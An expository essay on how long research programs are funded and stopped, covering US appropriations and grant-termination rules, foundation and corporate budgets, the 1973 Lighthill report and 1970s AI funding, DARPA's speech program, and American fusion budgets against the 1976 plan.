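# Funding volatility and political cancellation of long research programs, and the exposure of AI alignment research

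## How long research programs are paid for and how they are stopped

A long research program is an organized effort towards one research goal that needs about ten years or more of continuous support. Nuclear fusion is one example. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) traces American government spending on fusion back to 1951, and no power plant runs on it yet. Few funders commit money for that long. A legislature approves funding for a year, a foundation makes a grant for one year or perhaps five, and a company can change its research budget at any time. A program that reaches its twentieth year has therefore depended on many separate decisions to continue it. Many programs also face funding volatility, meaning large year-to-year changes in funding, up or down, that their own results do not explain.

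AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Donors have funded it since about 2000, and nobody can say when it will be finished, because methods that work on today's systems may fail on more capable future ones. Its funders, like the backers of a fusion reactor, must decide how long to keep supporting work whose benefits are uncertain and may be far off.

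### Who pays, and who can stop paying

In the United States, Congress funds research through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. It first passes an authorization, a law that sets up or continues a program and permits spending but releases no money. The money comes from a separate law, an appropriation, which Congress normally passes each year. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, explains that Congress may give a program less than the authorized sum, or nothing, for any reason, even if the authorization names a minimum amount. A ten-year authorization therefore doesn't guarantee ten years of funding. An agency that gets no money for an activity generally cannot continue it with funds meant for something else. If an authorization expires but Congress still appropriates money, the program continues.

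Authorizations have become shorter. Saturno cites 1965 testimony by the head of the federal budget bureau, who estimated that 95 percent of programs, excluding one-time projects, had long-term or indefinite authorizations at the end of the Second World War. By 1965, about a third of the budget depended on yearly renewal of the authorizing law as well as a yearly appropriation.

Congress often fails to finish its appropriations bills before the fiscal year begins on October 1. It then passes a continuing resolution, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* describes as temporary funding when the regular bills have not passed. The resolution in force in early December 2026 funds agencies at their 2026 levels until December 11, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Agencies therefore began the fiscal year with about ten weeks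 of funding, including for research programs planned to last a decade.

Most university researchers deal with an agency rather than Congress, and the agency can also end their funding. Federal regulations in the online eCFR allow an agency to end a grant under the terms of the award. To the extent the law allows, those terms can permit termination if the agency finds that the grant no longer serves the program's goals or the agency's priorities. The clause itself sets no notice period. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), the second Trump administration has often relied on such provisions to end billions of dollars' worth of grants.

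The rule proposed by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, would go further. It would let agencies end or suspend a grant whenever they judge it to be in their interest, and would have senior appointees check new grants against the President's policy priorities. Congress has barred OMB from finishing the rule, but only until the same December 11, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from AIBS, a society of biologists that opposes the change. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reported in November that the National Science Foundation had backed away for now from a plan to align its grantmaking with the proposal. AIBS warns that other agencies are still writing parts of the proposal into their policies.

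A philanthropic foundation answers to its board or a living donor, and it commits money one grant at a time. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, says its staff may ask for occasional updates after it has paid a grant. If the grant is eligible for renewal, they usually begin a new investigation as the end date approaches. Some grants run for several years. Open Philanthropy's grant announcement *Global Priorities Institute* describes one of £2,410,953 over five years, paid in yearly instalments to a research center at the University of Oxford.

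Estimates of how common multi-year funding is depend on what a survey asks. In GEO's *Flexible, Reliable Funding*, a survey of grantmakers, 87 percent reported giving multi-year funding in 2025, up from 79 percent in 2017. That figure can include foundations that make most of their grants for a single year. CEP's *From Belief to Practice* cites a 2026 survey that asked more narrowly about general operating support, which a group can spend as it needs. In that survey, 80 percent of foundations made such grants for a single year and only 32 percent made them for longer.

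A foundation rarely needs to cancel a grant, because it can let the grant run out. The group then has as much notice as the grant has time left. After that, it depends on its runway, which is the number of months it can keep working on the money it already holds, excluding instalments that a foundation has promised but not yet paid.

Companies pay for research out of their own budgets, which in AI must cover both researchers' salaries and computing time. They can reallocate computing time very quickly. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen said that every one to two months he and a colleague rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet and allocate computing time to match. The hardest decisions, he said, are about the projects that the company cannot fund for now. A team whose project is not funded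 may keep its jobs but lose its experiments, with no more than one or two months' warning. Chen also said that exploratory work uses more of OpenAI's computing than training the finished models does, and that the company had bet on reasoning in language models more than two years earlier, when the idea was unpopular. Frequent review therefore does not rule out patience, although a bet of about two years is still much shorter than a ten-year program.

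### Four kinds of interruption

Cancellation is a funder's decision to end a program before it reaches its goal, whatever the reason. Cancellations are usually dated and documented, so they are the easiest interruptions to count.

In a stretch-out, the funder keeps the project but slows it to fit a smaller yearly budget. The project retains its goal and, with luck, its core staff. The total cost rises because the funder pays the fixed costs for longer.

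A funder can also cut a whole field's budget without singling out any project. One laboratory then doesn't replace a researcher who leaves, and another takes fewer students, but no program formally ends, so the cut is hard to find in the records. It can also do damage that a single cancellation does not. When one project closes, its researchers can often move to a related one, but in a field-wide cut the related projects are short of money too.

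Finally, a program can keep its name while its purpose changes, which budget totals alone do not show. American fusion research came close to this in fiscal year 1996, when Congress cut the program by 40 percent, according to Rowberg, and told the Department of Energy to put more weight on the science of fusion and plasmas (the hot, electrically charged gases in which fusion takes place). Energy remained the official long-term goal, but the program's name changed slightly, from Magnetic Fusion Energy to Fusion Energy Sciences, and the program moved into the department's science account.

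None of these events is necessarily a failure, since stopping a program can be the right decision. The central idea may turn out to be wrong, or the cost may rise above anything the result could be worth, and further support then takes money from better work. Long commitments make it harder to stop a program when this happens. Hale (1987), an official of the Congressional Budget Office, made a related point about weapons to a Senate committee: buying them quickly tends to lower the price of each one, but it also limits the option to cancel a weapon that has become obsolete. A funder that promises twenty years of research money likewise gives up some of its freedom to cancel. Yearly decisions keep that freedom, but they also allow a program to be stopped for reasons unrelated to its results, such as an election or a fall in a donor's wealth.

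### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose that a program faces a 5 percent chance of cancellation every year, and that each year's decision is independent of the others. The chance that it survives any one year is 0.95, and the chance that it survives *n* years is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times:

- ten years: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60
- twenty years: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a funder renewed each program with 95 percent probability every year, almost two thirds of its twenty-year programs would end early. For a program to have a 90 percent chance of lasting twenty years, the yearly risk of non-renewal would have to be about half of one percent.

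In practice, the risk of cancellation is concentrated around changes of government, recessions, and the point when a project needs a much larger machine. Risk also differs between programs, which affects how many survive more than one might expect. If half of all programs carry no risk and the other half carry 10 percent a year, the average risk in the first year is still 5 percent. But 67 percent of programs last ten years and 56 percent last twenty, because the high-risk programs tend to be cancelled early and the safe ones remain. The average cancellation rate is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular program will last.

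The yearly decisions are also not independent. A cut this year can cause a missed milestone, which then becomes an argument for a further cut. Programs that rely on the same funder can also lose funding at the same time. The risk therefore depends on both the yearly odds and funder concentration, the degree to which a field's or group's money comes from one or a few sources.

### Why a slower program costs more

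A project might need $1 billion of work and also have fixed costs of $100 million a year for buildings, maintenance and the staff who keep the place running. Fixed costs come out of each year's budget first, and only the remainder pays for the work. The project's length in years is $1 billion divided by that remainder, and its total cost is that length times the yearly budget.

| Yearly budget | Left for the work itself | Years to finish | Total cost |
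|---|---|---|---|
| $350 million | $250 million | 4 | $1.4 billion |
| $200 million | $100 million | 10 | $2 billion |
| $150 million | $50 million | 20 | $3 billion |
| $100 million | nothing | never | no limit |

Cutting the budget from $350 million to $200 million reduces funding by 43 percent but yearly progress by 60 percent. At $100 million, the funder keeps an institution open but makes no progress toward the goal. American fusion planners foresaw this situation in 1976, when they drew up a lowest-budget path that never led to practical fusion power.

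Large projects do show the effect. The GAO's *Federal Research* (1993), an audit for Congress, put the cost of yearly funding limits on the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, at $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion. Hale's testimony describes some of the mechanisms in weapons production. Contractors told the Congressional Budget Office that stretch-outs could force them to lay off trained workers and store parts they had already bought, and that later design changes could make those parts useless. The office estimated that producing 50 percent faster would lower unit costs by 5 percent to more than 25 percent, depending on the weapon. But in its own analysis of budget data, fewer than half the weapons showed a significant effect. Research is also less repetitive than a production line, so these percentages do not apply to it, though research programs surely lose trained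 people too when they are stretched out.

A funder may still have a reason to go slowly. A faster program needs more money now, probably at the expense of something else, and money spent later is discounted. Hale reported that the Congressional Budget Office preferred to discount future sums by 2 percent a year after inflation, while the Defense Department used 10 percent. With payments at the end of each year, the ten-year version of the project above costs about 35 percent more than the four-year version at the 2 percent rate and about 11 percent more at the 10 percent rate. Neither figure includes the loss from getting the result six years later.

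## The cuts to AI research in Britain and the United States, 1969 to 1980

Artificial intelligence had been a named field for about fifteen years when its main public funders in Britain and the United States began to press for results. Britain certainly cut its support, though the published histories give few figures for the cut. In the United States, the purpose of the funding changed at least as much as the amount. The usual account, as in Wikipedia's *AI winter*, is simply that both countries cut their support and the field went through a "winter" from 1974 to 1980.

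### A quarrel at Edinburgh

Most of the British story concerns the University of Edinburgh, where Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker, started a small AI group in 1963. In 1966 he set up the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception with two Cambridge scientists, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins. According to Williams, Galanos and Yang's *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, a large grant from the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, paid for the department.

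Michie wanted design principles for intelligent robots, while the other two founders hoped to learn about the human mind by modelling it on a computer. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, describes further friction over administrative work and access to the computers. Gregory left in 1970. The university turned the department into a school run by a steering committee, but the quarrel continued. Howe (2007), who took over Gregory's group, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* that news of the discord reached the Science Research Council, which responded by commissioning a review of the whole field.

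The council also had to consider cost. Edinburgh and Sussex, the other main British center, both wanted the expensive American computers that most AI researchers in the United States used, and applications for AI grants were increasing.

Brian Flowers, the council's chairman, wrote to James Lighthill on 20 September 1971. Lighthill was a Cambridge applied mathematician, famous for his work on fluids, with no background in AI. He described his report as an independent, personal view by a lay person, but *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses his private papers to show that the council had given him a preliminary steer. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

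Lighthill may not have needed much steering toward a critical review. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. General AI was expensive and a long way from having users, so a reviewer with that belief was likely to be hard on it. Lighthill had also reviewed another long program in 1966, when he sat on a panel examining Culham Laboratory, the center of British fusion research, and wrote a minority report with Frank Jones of the electronics company Mullard. He spent 39 days on the AI review and charged the council £491.40.

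### Lighthill's case against the middle of the field

Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it early the next year with four responses. In that volume, the *Lighthill Report* (1973), Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues argue over whether AI is a single field.

Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines that read print, translate languages, assemble products or prove theorems. Lighthill judged it by whether it did better than ordinary engineering. Category C was the use of computers to model the central nervous system, and he judged it by whether it helped psychologists and neurobiologists. Category B lay between them, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". It included hand-eye machines, the analysis of visual scenes, conversation in ordinary language, and programs that played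 games or solved puzzles.

He thought that A and C had made respectable progress, though much less than their practitioners had expected. A fit well with computer science and control engineering, and C with psychology and neurobiology. He thought work in B was worth funding mainly if it helped the other two, and he concluded that it did not. Without B to connect A and C, he saw no unified subject called AI, and so no reason to fund one.

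Lighthill singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. As a problem gets larger, the number of possibilities that a program might have to examine grows far faster than the problem itself. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex who wrote the longest reply, gave the rule for a search. If there are *n* alternatives at each step and the solution is *r* steps away, there are *n* multiplied by itself *r* times, or *n*ʳ, paths to try. For a machine that checks a million paths a second, an invented example gives these times:

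| Steps to the solution | Time with 10 alternatives per step | Time with 3 alternatives per step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 second | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 12 | 11.6 days | half a second |
| 18 | about 32,000 years | 6.5 minutes |

Faster hardware barely helps in the middle column, because a machine a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time. Discarding most of the alternatives without examining them helps more, as in the right-hand column, where a program keeps three out of ten. A rule of thumb for choosing which to discard is called a heuristic. It can discard the right answer, but without it the search may never finish.

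Lighthill agreed that heuristics worked, but he complained that people had to supply them separately for each subject. DENDRAL could infer the structure of molecules because its builders had put in a great deal of chemistry. The best chess programs played like a good English club player, using a formula that human players had worked out for judging positions. Lighthill greatly admired Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could hold a conversation about colored blocks on a table. But even a slow conversation about so small a world required a large computer, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to handle a much larger world. He saw no sign of the general-purpose program that was the field's long-term goal.

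Lighthill was right about the timing. He reported a common view among those who had studied the work that general systems able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) observed that none of the AI systems then in commercial use had shown general human intelligence. But Lighthill had also ruled that speculation beyond the year 2000 was too uncertain to influence any present decision about research. Together, these two positions mean that only by-products can justify funding category B, however good the work is, because its goal cannot count as a reason. Any program with a goal more than about 28 years away would fail the same test.

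The published report contains no budget and does not recommend closing anything, and Lighthill removed his comments on particular British groups from it. He predicted that further failure in category B would reduce the category's prestige, "from which a diminution of funding will ultimately follow". Because his readers awarded the grants, this prediction was likely to be self-fulfilling.

### The replies

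Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic". He thought this middle category had its own aim, which was to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behavior, whether or not animals use them or they are useful in a factory. He thought that most of the useful ideas had passed from B to the other two categories, including the list-processing languages in which AI researchers wrote their programs. Robots were also useful to science, because researchers had discovered how messy real images are only when they made machines look at real objects. AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and finding ways round it was a large part of their work.

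Michie made a similar point with an analogy. Engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics, but the theory, not the tunnel, is the bridge between aircraft design and the flight of birds. He also attacked how Lighthill conducted the review. According to Michie, Lighthill listed the leading Americans as sources because he had read their papers, and had not asked for their opinions, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. Michie's objections to the three categories are a little awkward, however, because, as Agar points out, Michie himself had drawn the field as two bells of a dumbbell joined by a bridge with a question mark on it, in a report to the council in the mid-1960s.

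John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, thought the classification left out the subject of AI altogether. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he argued that problem solving depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether a brain or a computer is playing, so researchers can study the structure of such problems without studying brains or building products. He also wrote that people had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the start, and that heuristics, in the usual sense of the word, were devices for reducing it.

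Sutherland was nearly as hard on his own colleagues. He said that too many papers announced that a computer had done something for the first time without explaining how, and that some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published wrong predictions of what computers would achieve by certain dates. Even Lighthill's strongest critics accepted much of what he said about broken promises, but they disagreed with the conclusions he drew. Sutherland thought a missed forecast had no bearing on the value of what the researchers had found.

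The disagreement is about whether there are general principles of intelligence, apart from facts about brains and facts about particular tasks. Category B is a science if such principles exist, and otherwise a collection of demonstrations. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly agreed with Lighthill, put the question in roughly this form. He mentioned one general result about heuristic search that researchers had already proved, and said he did not expect much more. Sutherland answered that nobody could know yet. Lighthill could not have tested either position in the two months he spent on the question, but a funder still had to choose between them.

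The defenders also disagreed among themselves. Longuet-Higgins, still at Edinburgh, took Lighthill's side on most points and argued that AI was valuable mainly for what it could reveal about human thought. Sutherland wanted category B funded but said that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once, because there were too few first-class people to use it. He proposed five to seven years of generous support for anyone who could make a real contribution, along with an American computer and money for students. Michie rejected Sutherland's description of British AI. In the spring of 1973, eleven American researchers and, separately, the head of the robotics group at the Stanford Research Institute wrote to Flowers in support of the field.

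### What happened to the Edinburgh group

Bushell writes that the council's money for basic AI research dried up quickly, and Howe recalls "a massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics that lasted a decade. The university's own inquiry recommended in 1974 that AI research continue in a smaller administrative structure. A single Department of Artificial Intelligence replaced the school. Michie got a separate research unit, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex.

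By 1979 the new department had four academic staff, according to Williams and colleagues. This is the best available figure for the British cut, but it excludes Michie's unit, and there is no matching count for 1973. Part of the shrinkage was also a transfer, because two of the department's leading researchers, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, moved to computer science at the same university in 1979. The figure shows that Britain's largest AI center had become very small, but not how many posts were lost because of the report.

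In October 1982 Needham and a colleague, Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, reviewed British AI and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. This is fairly strong evidence that the group had been run down, since Needham had sided with Lighthill nine years earlier. But Lighthill claimed in a letter of November 1982, which Agar quotes, that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by allowing the university to sideline Michie.

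Some good work still came out of the lean years. David Warren's version of the programming language Prolog came into wide use, and Alan Bundy's group wrote programs that solved school mechanics problems. The department also began to teach undergraduates, which the earlier Edinburgh groups had not done, launching its first course in 1974 and an introductory one in 1978. Before the report, other departments with heavy teaching loads had resented a group that did mostly research and got much publicity. Teaching gave the university a reason to keep AI staff whatever the research council decided, but it did not pay for robots. The department grew again only when the government's Alvey program brought new money in 1983, and its academic staff rose from four to fifteen.

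### American money with a military purpose

American AI research had a richer funder in the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (later renamed DARPA), which had paid for most of it since the early 1960s. The agency chose a few groups, mainly at MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon University, and largely left them alone. According to the National Research Council, a project on shared computing at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million yearly budget on AI, with few specific objectives. The agency held no formal competitions for this money and required no particular product.

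Funding conditions tightened from 1969. Lawrence Roberts, the new head of the agency's computing office, gave AI a formal program and its own line in the budget. This made the spending visible, so officials had to defend it to the Department of Defense and to Congress. Congress passed the Mansfield amendment the same year, when many people were worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War. The amendment restricted the department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. (Haigh dates the restriction on the agency to 1973.) This applied regardless of whether AI was making progress. Researchers now had to explain how their work would soon be useful to the armed forces.

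Lighthill's report reached Washington after this change had begun, so it cannot have caused it, though it may have pushed it further. The National Research Council links the report to a Department of Defense panel on DARPA's AI program. The panel included some of the field's leaders and raised several of the same questions as the report. Its work informed George Heilmeier, a former research manager at the electronics company RCA who became DARPA's director. DARPA then moved money out of robotics and towards research with a defined mission. Haigh, however, considers it unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial British laboratory set off cuts abroad, and the order of events fits either view.

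The new priorities most hurt the robotics group at the Stanford Research Institute, which was separate from Stanford's own AI laboratory. The group had built Shakey, a mobile robot, and produced lasting work on planning and machine vision in the process. But it had committed itself heavily to robotics, and the agency now judged the project by more immediate military uses.

By contrast, the National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not stop "or even diminish much", although the agency asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. Researchers there could reasonably have felt that the good years were over even though their budgets stayed nearly level, because they had lost the freedom to choose a problem and follow it for a decade. In this kind of interruption, a program's purpose changes while it keeps its name and, in this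 case, most of its money.

### The speech program

DARPA's Speech Understanding Research program shows how the new arrangements worked. Roberts started it in 1971, against the advice of a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. He wanted a machine that could follow 10,000 words of English spoken by anyone, but his advisers persuaded him to accept a smaller goal for the first five years. He intended a second five-year project to follow. The program's $3 million a year went to groups at Carnegie Mellon, the Stanford Research Institute, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, with smaller contracts elsewhere.

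Raj Reddy, who helped build Carnegie Mellon's systems, compared the goals with the results for the best of them, Harpy, which his group first demonstrated in September 1976. The figures below come from Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*:

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Sentences with the wrong meaning | under 10 percent | 5 percent |
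| Computing needed per second of speech | about 300 million instructions | roughly a tenth of that |

Harpy represented all the speech it could recognize as one large network, in which each path was a permitted sentence with a particular pronunciation. As the sound came in, the program followed several paths at once. At each step it kept the best path and those that matched nearly as well, and dropped the rest, a method called beam search. This limited the exponential growth in possibilities and avoided backtracking.

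This result is evidence partly against Lighthill and partly for him. He had written that money spent on recognizing ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and that programs which learned from one speaker after another could cope only with tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. Three years after the council published those remarks, Harpy used heuristic search to recognize speech with a thousand-word vocabulary. But it had a fixed grammar, a single task (retrieving documents) and sound patterns fitted to each speaker. It depended on detailed knowledge of a narrow domain, and Lighthill had said that success would come from such knowledge. Carnegie Mellon's other entry, Hearsay-II, had a more flexible design that Reddy's group hoped would work on other problems. With the same grammar as Harpy, it got the meaning wrong 16 percent of the time and missed the target.

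Reddy called the program one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget, but some DARPA managers thought it had failed. According to the National Research Council, nobody had settled the full details of the tests at the start, so people could dispute whether Harpy had met the goals. DARPA ended the program and did not fund the second five years.

Carnegie Mellon therefore lost a renewal that it had reason to expect. At the first project's rate of $3 million a year, a second five-year project would have brought all the groups together another $15 million. Carnegie Mellon would have received only a share of that, and the council's history does not give the size of the share. The first five years ran their full course, so nobody broke a formal commitment, but the decision cancelled a ten-year plan halfway through if judged by Roberts's original aim of 10,000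 words from any speaker.

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, after an eight-year gap in such government support. This time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Statistical work on speech had survived the gap because a company was willing to pay for it. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach as students at Carnegie Mellon during the earlier program, went to IBM in 1975 and later founded Dragon Systems. In 1997 Dragon released a dictation program for continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Shakey's builders had no other funder ready when DARPA lost interest in robots.

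### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh denies that AI collapsed in the 1970s, though he accepts that it did in the late 1980s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, after what were supposedly the worst years, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so SIGART's growth was much more than a general rise in the number of computer scientists. By the end of the period, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

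The field's main international conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977, and American researchers founded a national association for AI in 1979. Haigh also found, using Google's database of printed books, that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. Its use had stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age.

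These measures of interest are good evidence that people were not abandoning the subject, but they do not measure funding. Someone working on databases could join SIGART out of curiosity, and the group's own bulletin counted among the field's researchers some scattered people in other areas who thought AI might be relevant to them. The book data are weaker still, because a book attacking AI uses the phrase as often as one supporting it, and several such attacks appeared in those years. Haigh only suspects that the number of students taking AI courses also grew. Edinburgh's new undergraduate courses fit that guess, but they are one case.

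The case for a winter rests mostly on the recollections of people at a few famous laboratories. Haigh points out that these researchers and their students gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their troubles came to be treated as the history of the field. Their accounts are good evidence of how the relationship with DARPA changed but poor evidence that total spending fell, and the National Research Council's finding about the three main universities counts against a large fall. A yearly series of AI grants in both countries from 1969 to 1980 would settle the question, but neither side has produced one.

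The available evidence suggests Haigh is right that the field as a whole kept growing. The cuts may still have been serious for the people they affected. Membership growth did not help a robot builder at the Stanford Research Institute whose sponsor had changed its mind, or an Edinburgh researcher whose grant the council would not renew.

How badly the cuts hurt a research group depended a good deal on whether it had other funders. Haigh argues that early AI was so exposed because a handful of laboratories did most of the work, needed very expensive computers, and for decades produced little that a company would buy. A lecturer elsewhere with an interest in AI had no large defense contract to lose. But reliance on DARPA does not fully explain which groups lost funding, since MIT and Stanford also relied on it heavily and kept most of their money. The groups hurt most depended on one funder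 and had specialized in work that the funder had turned against.

A field with several funders is not always safer than a field with one, because the funders may all take the same advice. This happened to American research on machine translation before Lighthill wrote his report. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA jointly sponsored a scientific panel to assess the field's progress. The panel reported in 1966 that the results were poor, and American funding for the subject largely ended.

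## Fusion budgets from the 1976 plan to 2026

American fusion research has the yearly budget records that are missing for AI in the 1970s. Rowberg lists congressional funding from 1951 to 2000, and federal planners estimated in 1976 what each year's work toward a power plant would cost. Comparing the two shows how far funding fell short of the estimates. It is harder to determine whether the shortfall is the reason there is still no plant.

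### What a fusion reactor has to achieve

A fusion reactor releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, normally those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so operators have to heat the fuel to about 100 million degrees. Magnetic fields hold the resulting plasma away from the walls. The plasma must be dense enough, and keep its heat long enough, for the reactions to release at least as much energy as the heating uses. Researchers track this with Q, the fusion power produced divided by the power used to heat the plasma. A Q of 1 is breakeven, and Rowberg says a working reactor needs a Q above 10.

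A large plasma has less surface for its volume than a small one, so it cools more slowly. This is the main reason each step needs a bigger machine. The newest large American experiment in 1976 had a plasma radius of about half a meter, and planners expected a reactor to need 2 to 4 meters. Costs rise steeply with size. Rowberg cites 1999 estimates that the first exploration of a concept costs less than $10 million and a proof of principle $10 million to $100 million. The last stage before a demonstration plant costs $500 million to $3 billion, plus $50 million to $300 million a year to run. A fusion program therefore cannot reach its goal on a steady budget unless it ends most of its other work to pay for each new machine.

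### Five paths to a power plant

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) describes five paths, called Logics, and estimates when each would lead to a demonstration reactor, a plant from which industry could design commercial reactors. The government's fusion office offered several paths because the need for fusion, and the money for it, were "finally decided by others".

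| Path | How money limits the work | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from fiscal 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, level of effort | Research continues at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | not given |
| II, moderately expanding | New projects wait until funds are free | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III, aggressive | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
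| IV, accelerated | Money is a secondary limit | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V, maximum effective effort | Funders meet all reasonable requests at once | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The planners warned that on path I "a practical fusion power system might never be built". They worked out path III in most detail. It relied mainly on the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber that Soviet physicists had invented, and called for four major machines. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would start in 1981. A machine to test ignition, the point at which the plasma keeps itself hot, would follow in the mid-1980s, then an experimental power reactor in the early 1990s and the demonstration plant in 1998.

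Faster paths were cheaper, up to a point. Construction cost between $5.1 billion and $5.7 billion on paths II, III and IV, but laboratory operations cost $10.1 billion on path II, which would run until 2005, and $8.3 billion on path IV, which would end in 1993. This added cost of a longer schedule is the stretch-out effect. Path V cost the most because it required building many more machines at the same time.

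The planners treated these dates as provisional. They planned to formally assess the tokamak in 1979, rating its physics and its engineering as good, fair or poor. Their pessimistic case moved the path III demonstration from 1998 to 2005. If the physics was poor, they would reassess in 1982, and for that case they gave no date for a plant. They also planned to assess two rival designs, the magnetic mirror in 1982 and the theta pinch in 1985.

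### What Congress actually paid

Rowberg gives appropriations in both nominal dollars and constant year-2000 dollars. His constant-dollar figure for 1978 is 2.44 times the nominal one, so dividing his constant-dollar figures by 2.44 converts them to the 1978 dollars used in the plan.

| Fiscal year | Path III | Path II | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $410 million | $303 million | $325 million |
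| 1982 | $755 million | $403 million | $322 million |
| 1986 | $794 million | $506 million | $231 million |
| 1990 | $746 million | $613 million | $173 million |
| 1995 | $1,041 million | $600 million | $168 million |

Between fiscal 1978 and 1998, Congress appropriated about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, or 29 percent of what path III required. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) graphs the same comparison, with the actual budget falling below the planned one.

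The table also shows that Congress paid slightly more than path II called for in 1978 and 1979, so the program did not start out on path I. Funding fell below path II when that path required growth and the budget stayed flat. After inflation, fusion funding peaked in fiscal 1977, which began less than three months after the date on the plan, so Congress never provided the real growth that any of the faster paths depended on.

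### A law without money

Congress tried to speed up the program. The administration chose a slower pace than path III in 1976, and officials told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a demonstration reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. The committee called this slippage "unacceptable" and added funds to the authorization. In 1979 a House committee asked the Department of Energy, which had taken over the program, to price demonstration plants for 1995 and for 2000. The totals were almost the same, at $12.1 billion and $11.9 billion in 1981 dollars, but the faster plan would have cost more than $1 billion in some years, while the slower one would have peaked at $700 million. Rowberg thinks these high annual sums were probably why the department did not choose the faster plan. Legislators vote on one year's spending at a time, so a program with a lower total cost can be harder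 to pass if its most expensive year costs more.

President Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act on October 7, 1980. It set targets of 1990 for an engineering test device and 2000 for a demonstration plant, and Dean describes it as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort. The act authorized the program but did not appropriate money for it. The appropriation rose from $355 million to $394 million in fiscal 1981, but inflation absorbed almost all of the increase. Congress and the new administration never carried out the act.

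Fusion nevertheless did better than most energy research in Ronald Reagan's first years as president. His administration thought private companies should pay for technologies close to the market, and it requested $242 million for renewable energy research, down from the previous request of $654 million. It requested $460 million for fusion, up from $396 million, because it considered long-term research a proper job for government. The distance of the goal protected the fusion program, whereas Lighthill had refused to count a distant goal as a reason to fund AI.

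The protection lasted until about 1984. That year, House appropriators expressed concern about the department's statements that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. They recommended $64 million less than the administration requested for fiscal 1985, and the administration then sharply lowered its request for 1986. By fiscal 1988, the appropriation was 37 percent below its 1984 level after adjusting for inflation.

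### The machine that never ran

The best-known cancellation was MFTF-B, a magnetic mirror machine at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. A mirror machine holds plasma in a straight tube, with stronger magnetic fields at the ends that reflect most of the escaping particles. The department spent close to $400 million on MFTF-B, completed it in 1986 and mothballed it without running an experiment. *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* (Conn, 1999) explains that a level budget could not cover the operating costs of both MFTF-B and TFTR. Existing mirror machines were also performing below expectations, while tokamak results were strong.

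The final decision was more reasonable than it looks. The department could not recover what it had spent on construction, so in 1986 it only had to decide whether the results would be worth the cost of running the machine. It probably made its mistake earlier, when it committed to two large machines that it could operate together only if its budget kept growing.

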